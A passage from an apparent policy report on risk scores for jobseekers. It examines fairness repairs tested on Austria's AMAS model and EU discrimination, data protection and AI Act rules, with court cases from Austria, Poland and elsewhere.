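| The scores are calibrated, but the service misses more people in one group | Change the threshold, the number of places or what a flag leads to | Recalibrating would make accurate scores wrong |
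| The model can't separate high from low risk in a group with thin records | Collect better records, and meanwhile let caseworkers assess this group without the score | Recalibration hardly changes who ranks above whom |
| Caseworkers almost never depart from the score | Restrict its use, for example to offering extra help | A more accurate score gives them even less reason to check it |
| The model does no better than a simple rule, or than treating everyone alike | Withdraw it | The benefit is too small to justify any gap |

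The service should fix the earliest fault first, because a remedy at a later stage can make things worse. In the example of the two groups, the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the people in each group who found work, but faulty records made the figure for group B look like 25 per cent. A service that relied on the records could lower group B's recorded figure to 20 per cent by cancelling a fifth of its flags at random. The model had been treating both groups alike, with a false negative rate of 40 per cent, and this change would raise group B's real rate to 52 per cent.

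If the service withdraws a score, rules or caseworkers will decide who gets help, and the service should measure their errors too. It should also go back to the people it has already overlooked, since it has their names and scores and many of them will still be unemployed.

### Equalising the error rates in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues tested several such repairs on their data about young jobseekers in Vienna. They applied one to both their reconstruction of AMAS and a logistic regression they had trained. They report results for the others only on their own models. A high-chance rating is a harmful error here when the person then misses the employment target. The AMAS reconstruction gave that rating to about 19 per cent of the women who missed the target and none of the men who missed it.

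To repair AMAS, they applied equalised odds postprocessing, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its ratings until the error rates for women and men match. They describe this as giving each sex its own threshold, but the version in AIF360, the IBM toolkit they used, changes some ratings at random. For each sex, it calculates the probability that a person with a high-chance rating should keep it and the probability that a person without one should get it.

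One possible adjustment to the Vienna data would let each woman with a high-chance rating keep it with a probability of 60 per cent. All men with that rating would keep it, and one in ten of the other men would receive it by lot. Among people who missed the target, 11 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men would then have a high-chance rating. Among those who reached it, about 15 per cent of both women and men would have one.

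By the paper's measures, the method reduced the gap between women and men from 19 to 4 percentage points among people who missed the target, and from 19 to −2 points among people who reached it. Accuracy fell from 67 to 64 per cent. Precision, the share of high-chance ratings that were right, fell from 50 to 38 per cent.

The counts below reproduce the paper's rates for the 204 test cases, except for one reweighing figure, which is a percentage point off. "Wrong" means the model gave a high-chance rating to someone who missed the target.

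| | Accuracy | Right high-chance ratings | Wrong, women (of 53) | Wrong, men (of 83) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMAS | 67% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| AMAS, error rates equalised | 64% | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Retrained regression | 69% | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Retrained, reweighed | 66% | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Retrained, sex disguised in the data | 64% | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Retrained, error rates equalised | 65% | 19 | 10 | 13 |
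| Full support for everyone | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equalising the error rates of AMAS raised the number of people who would wrongly lose priority for support from 10 to 15, with three fewer women and eight more men affected. New errors about men were almost inevitable because AMAS had made none, so the rates could be matched only by introducing some or by removing every error about women. The new errors also look random. The adjusted version gave a high-chance rating to 13 men, up from two, but only three of the additional 11 had reached the target, about as many as random selection would produce.

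### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing, the other main remedy they tried, changes what the model learns. It needs a model that the researchers can retrain, so they applied it to their own logistic regression and not to AMAS. Each person in the training data gets the weight

*W* = P(*A*) × P(*Y*) / P(*A*, *Y*)

where *A* is the person's sex and *Y* is whether they reached the target. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if sex and finding work were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is.

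Women who missed the target made up 24.1 per cent of people in the training data. Women were 40.3 per cent of the total and 66 per cent of everyone missed the target, so the expected share would be 26.6 per cent if sex and outcome were unrelated. Dividing the expected share by the actual share gives these women a weight of 1.10. Women who reached the target were more common than expected, so their weight is 0.85. For men, the weights are 0.94 for those who missed the target and 1.15 for those who reached it. The weights change the share who reached the target from 40 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men to 34 per cent of both, so the model no longer learns that women do better.

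The gap in false negative rates fell from 23 to 9 points, and accuracy fell from 69 to 66 per cent. Reweighing was the only remedy in the table that didn't increase the number of people wrongly rated as high chance. It moved the errors from women to men, and it recognised fewer of the people who would find work, 15 instead of 21.

Whether reweighing makes the model fairer depends on why the women did better. If they really had better prospects, reweighing teaches the model something false. If they only took more short jobs, as Achterhold and colleagues suspect they might have, the label is flawed and reweighing corrects for it only crudely.

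Other methods did worse or gave unclear results. Disguising each person's sex in the data before training narrowed the gap in false negative rates to 6 points but produced more wrong ratings than any other method. A regression trained under a fairness constraint reportedly had equal false negative rates for women and men, but its published figures can't all be right. They imply that it gave women high-chance ratings about 3 points more often than men, while the paper reports 12. A method that changes only the ratings of people close to the threshold had no effect because too few people were that close.

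### Is the loss tolerable?

Achterhold and colleagues call the drop in performance tolerable and write in their abstract that most of the remedies improved fairness without compromising performance. Elsewhere they say that the adjusted AMAS performed worst of all the models. Both descriptions have some basis. The fall in accuracy from 67 to 64 per cent amounts to six people out of 204, which could easily be chance, and the gaps shrank at every threshold above 30 per cent.

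But the adjustment should be judged by which errors it causes, not by its accuracy. The researchers argue that the worse error for jobseekers is being denied help they need, and the adjustment increased the rate of that error by half. It is hard to recommend the adjustment when it equalises a harm by spreading it to more people.

The better option is the last row of the table, giving every young person full support. It is as accurate as AMAS, treats women and men alike and misses nobody. It takes 20 more places than AMAS, and half of them would go to people who turned out to need them. The service's own rules for young people may already have provided for it. The Vienna test therefore supports withdrawing the score, at least for this age group and this threshold. The sample is small, and a national test could still show that the model was more useful than it appears here.

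A service that adjusts its ratings should record whose rating changed. Achterhold and colleagues couldn't identify these people, which they regard as a weakness of the methods. This weakness would be serious in practice, because a jobseeker who loses a training place is entitled to ask why.

### When a gap becomes discrimination

Under EU equality law, a service discriminates directly if it treats someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. It discriminates indirectly if a rule that looks neutral puts people with that attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The law is broadest for ethnic origin, where it covers social protection in general. For sex, age, disability and religion, it covers areas including vocational guidance and training.

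A gap in error rates is therefore at most the start of a case. Someone who complains has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and can use statistics to do so. The service then has to prove that it had a good enough reason.

No EU rule sets how large the gap has to be. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a counterpart to the American four-fifths benchmark for selection rates. The EU's Court of Justice has asked whether a "considerably" smaller share of one group meets a condition. In a 1999 case from Britain, 77 per cent of men and 69 per cent of women met a condition for bringing unfair dismissal claims. The court thought this difference didn't look considerable, but that a smaller gap that persisted for years might be enough.

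A fixed number would not settle much, because the same ratings can pass or fail depending on which outcome the auditor counts. In the Vienna test, AMAS gave a high-chance rating to 2 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.08. It left 98 per cent of men and 79 per cent of women with full support, a ratio of 0.80. The first ratio falls far below the American benchmark, and the second just passes it.

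Most of the argument will probably be about justification, where an audit can help either side. Saving scarce places for the people who need them is surely a legitimate aim. To show that a score is an appropriate way to do this, the service needs evidence that it predicts better than the alternatives. The Flemish service could point out that its model was more accurate than flagging everyone with little education, and wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups. The Austrian service would have had trouble defending the young-adult model if the Vienna results held up nationally. Necessity is harder to prove. If an auditor's grid contains an equally accurate model with half the gap, the service has to explain why it doesn't use that one.

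A complaint can also fail because the disadvantaged group isn't legally protected, as happened with "origin" in Denmark. In a 2017 case about a Danish car loan, the Court of Justice had similarly held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. Complaints from jobseekers whom a model misjudges because their diploma is foreign may fail for the same reason.

### Are separate thresholds lawful?

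Giving each group its own threshold can equalise error rates, but two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their sex or origin. That looks like direct discrimination, which a service can justify only in narrow circumstances. (EU law is more lenient on age, and allows differences of treatment if they are objectively justified.) Good statistics aren't necessarily a defence. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums on the basis of statistics.

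EU law permits positive action, which covers measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. In two German cases about public-sector jobs in the 1990s, the EU's Court of Justice first rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority in fields where they were underrepresented. It then accepted a priority rule that let the employer take account of a particular man's circumstances. By analogy, it seems defensible to lower a threshold so that more migrants are offered help, with a caseworker looking at each case. The Vienna adjustment, which took support away from men so that their error rate matched women's, seems much harder to defend. There appears to be no European ruling on separate thresholds for jobseekers' scores, so a service that uses them takes a legal risk.

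Remedies that apply to everyone are safer. The service can move the common threshold, add places, make a compulsory course voluntary, or record foreign qualifications properly. Reweighing is in between, because it uses sex to train the model but needn't use it to score a person, provided the developers also leave sex out of the inputs.

### Automated decisions and the Austrian ban

AMAS ended because of data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and laws that allow such decisions and contain suitable safeguards.

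The Austrian employment service planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, sets out the authority's reasons. The authority held that a score is new information about a person, so a law should have mentioned profiling expressly. It also considered AMAS an automated decision, because only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision and in some cases they might rely on the score alone.

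The service appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. The authority then appealed, and three years later the Supreme Administrative Court ruled partly for each side.

The court found that the service had a sufficient legal basis because the employment service act lists the data that the service may process and describes the task clearly. Parliament didn't have to describe the scoring itself. The court also found that helping people into work was a substantial public interest, which justified the use of health data.

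The court sent the case back to the lower court on the question of automated decisions. Two weeks earlier, the Court of Justice had ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's answer depends heavily on it. The Austrian judges applied this to AMAS. Advisers' formal right to decide did not by itself keep AMAS outside Article 22, because the score might still largely determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it. If the score was decisive, AMAS was unlawful unless a law specifically allowed it, and the employment service act did not.

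In its second ruling, on 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes what persuaded the court. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before settling on an assessment. They were authorised, and sometimes obliged, to depart from the score, and the system could not overwrite their corrections. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague to check it. The service also monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if an adviser accepted every score.

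Eurofound notes that the court did not allow a further ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. It also summarises the ruling as finding that AMAS was not prohibited profiling. The Supreme Administrative Court had no doubt that AMAS was profiling, so this summary is easy to misread. The dispute was about whether the profile amounted to a decision.

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes the head of the service, Johannes Kopf, as saying that the ban had also covered storing the data, so the service had already had to delete everything in autumn 2020, including development work worth about 2.5 million euros. This doesn't fit with PPC Land's report that the voluntary pilot continued until the courts had decided. Kopf said too much time had passed to revive AMAS, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

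The deletion also means nobody can test the real system any longer. An authority that stops the use of a risk score should let the employment service or a third party keep a sealed copy of the model, the scores and the later outcomes for auditors.

According to PPC Land, the second ruling rests largely on guidelines, training and technical safeguards, which show how advisers were supposed to work. An auditor could have provided better evidence by testing how much advisers relied on the score in practice. The court would also have needed to know what support people lost because of a low score, and accounts differ. Achterhold and colleagues write that the low-chance group would have received no support measures from the service itself, whereas PPC Land reports that the group kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of measures and lost only expensive specialist training.

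### Poland and the other cases

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a computer system to score unemployed people on 24 questions and assign them one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, so their right to overrule the computer had little practical effect. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that a statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, should have specified which data the offices could use for profiling. Profiling ended in 2019.

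The Polish tribunal objected to how the state had made the rules. It did not find that the profiles were inaccurate or that they misjudged one group more than another. The same is true of most cases in this field.

| System | What happened | Legal issue | Role of error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish profiles | Abolished in 2019 | No statute specifying the data | None |
| AMAS, Austria | Banned in 2020, cleared in 2025, never revived | Legal basis and automated decisions | None; the first test by sex came out in 2025 |
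| Danish tool | Allowed in 2022 | Whether "origin" means ethnic origin | None; the board did not consider the audit published three months earlier |
| SyRI, Netherlands (welfare fraud) | Ruled unlawful in 2020 | Right to private life | Not the ground of the ruling |

By contrast, the Flemish service still scores jobseekers, despite the large gap in error rates that the audit found. So a court's decision to stop or clear a system is no evidence of whether its predictions were fair. The Austrian courts never decided whether lowering a woman's score, or counting care duties only for women, was sex discrimination, and the data protection authority had not based its ban on discrimination.

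In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation, in terms they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending them a formula isn't enough. The case concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract of ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. Under this ruling, an employment service that equalised its error rates by selecting some jobseekers at random would have to tell those who asked that they had been chosen that way.

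### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A score that determines access to training or counselling probably qualifies, though whether a particular course is "essential" is debatable. Tools that filter candidates for vacancies, like the one in Barcelona, are listed separately under employment. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human decision, but never those that profile people, so a service that profiles jobseekers can't claim the exemption because caseworkers make the final decision.

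An employment service that uses a cruder method may fall outside the EU AI Act, because the Act does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. A points scheme like the Catalan one is therefore probably not covered, even though it predicted long-term unemployment worse than the statistical models did.

An employment service that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using it, including which groups it could harm and what the service will do if that happens
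- give the job of overseeing it to people with the training and authority to overrule it
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative
- monitor how it works, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it poses a risk
- register its use in an EU database
- tell jobseekers that the system is involved in decisions about them, and explain its role to those whom a decision seriously affects
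- keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Keeping scores for six months is not long enough for an audit. When the model predicts twelve months' unemployment, nobody knows whether a score was right until at least a year later, so the service should keep scores for two or three years if data protection law allows it.

A service that develops its own model, as the Flemish one did, also has the duties of a provider. It must examine the training data for bias, document the model, and state how accurate it is, including for particular groups where appropriate. For this type of system, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Act doesn't require an independent audit and sets no limit on differences in error rates.

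These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which would include jobseeker scores, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to a trade association notice, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Galdón-Clavell also gives the 2027 date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text they agreed in June, explains that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready in time.

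Scoring systems already in use may have longer to comply. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, public authorities had until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless they significantly changed the design before then. A service that retrains its model every year should check whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant change.

The amendment helps auditors in one respect, by letting the organisations that use a system, and not only its providers, use sensitive data to test for bias. That permission applies before December 2027, as do the duties under equality and data protection law.
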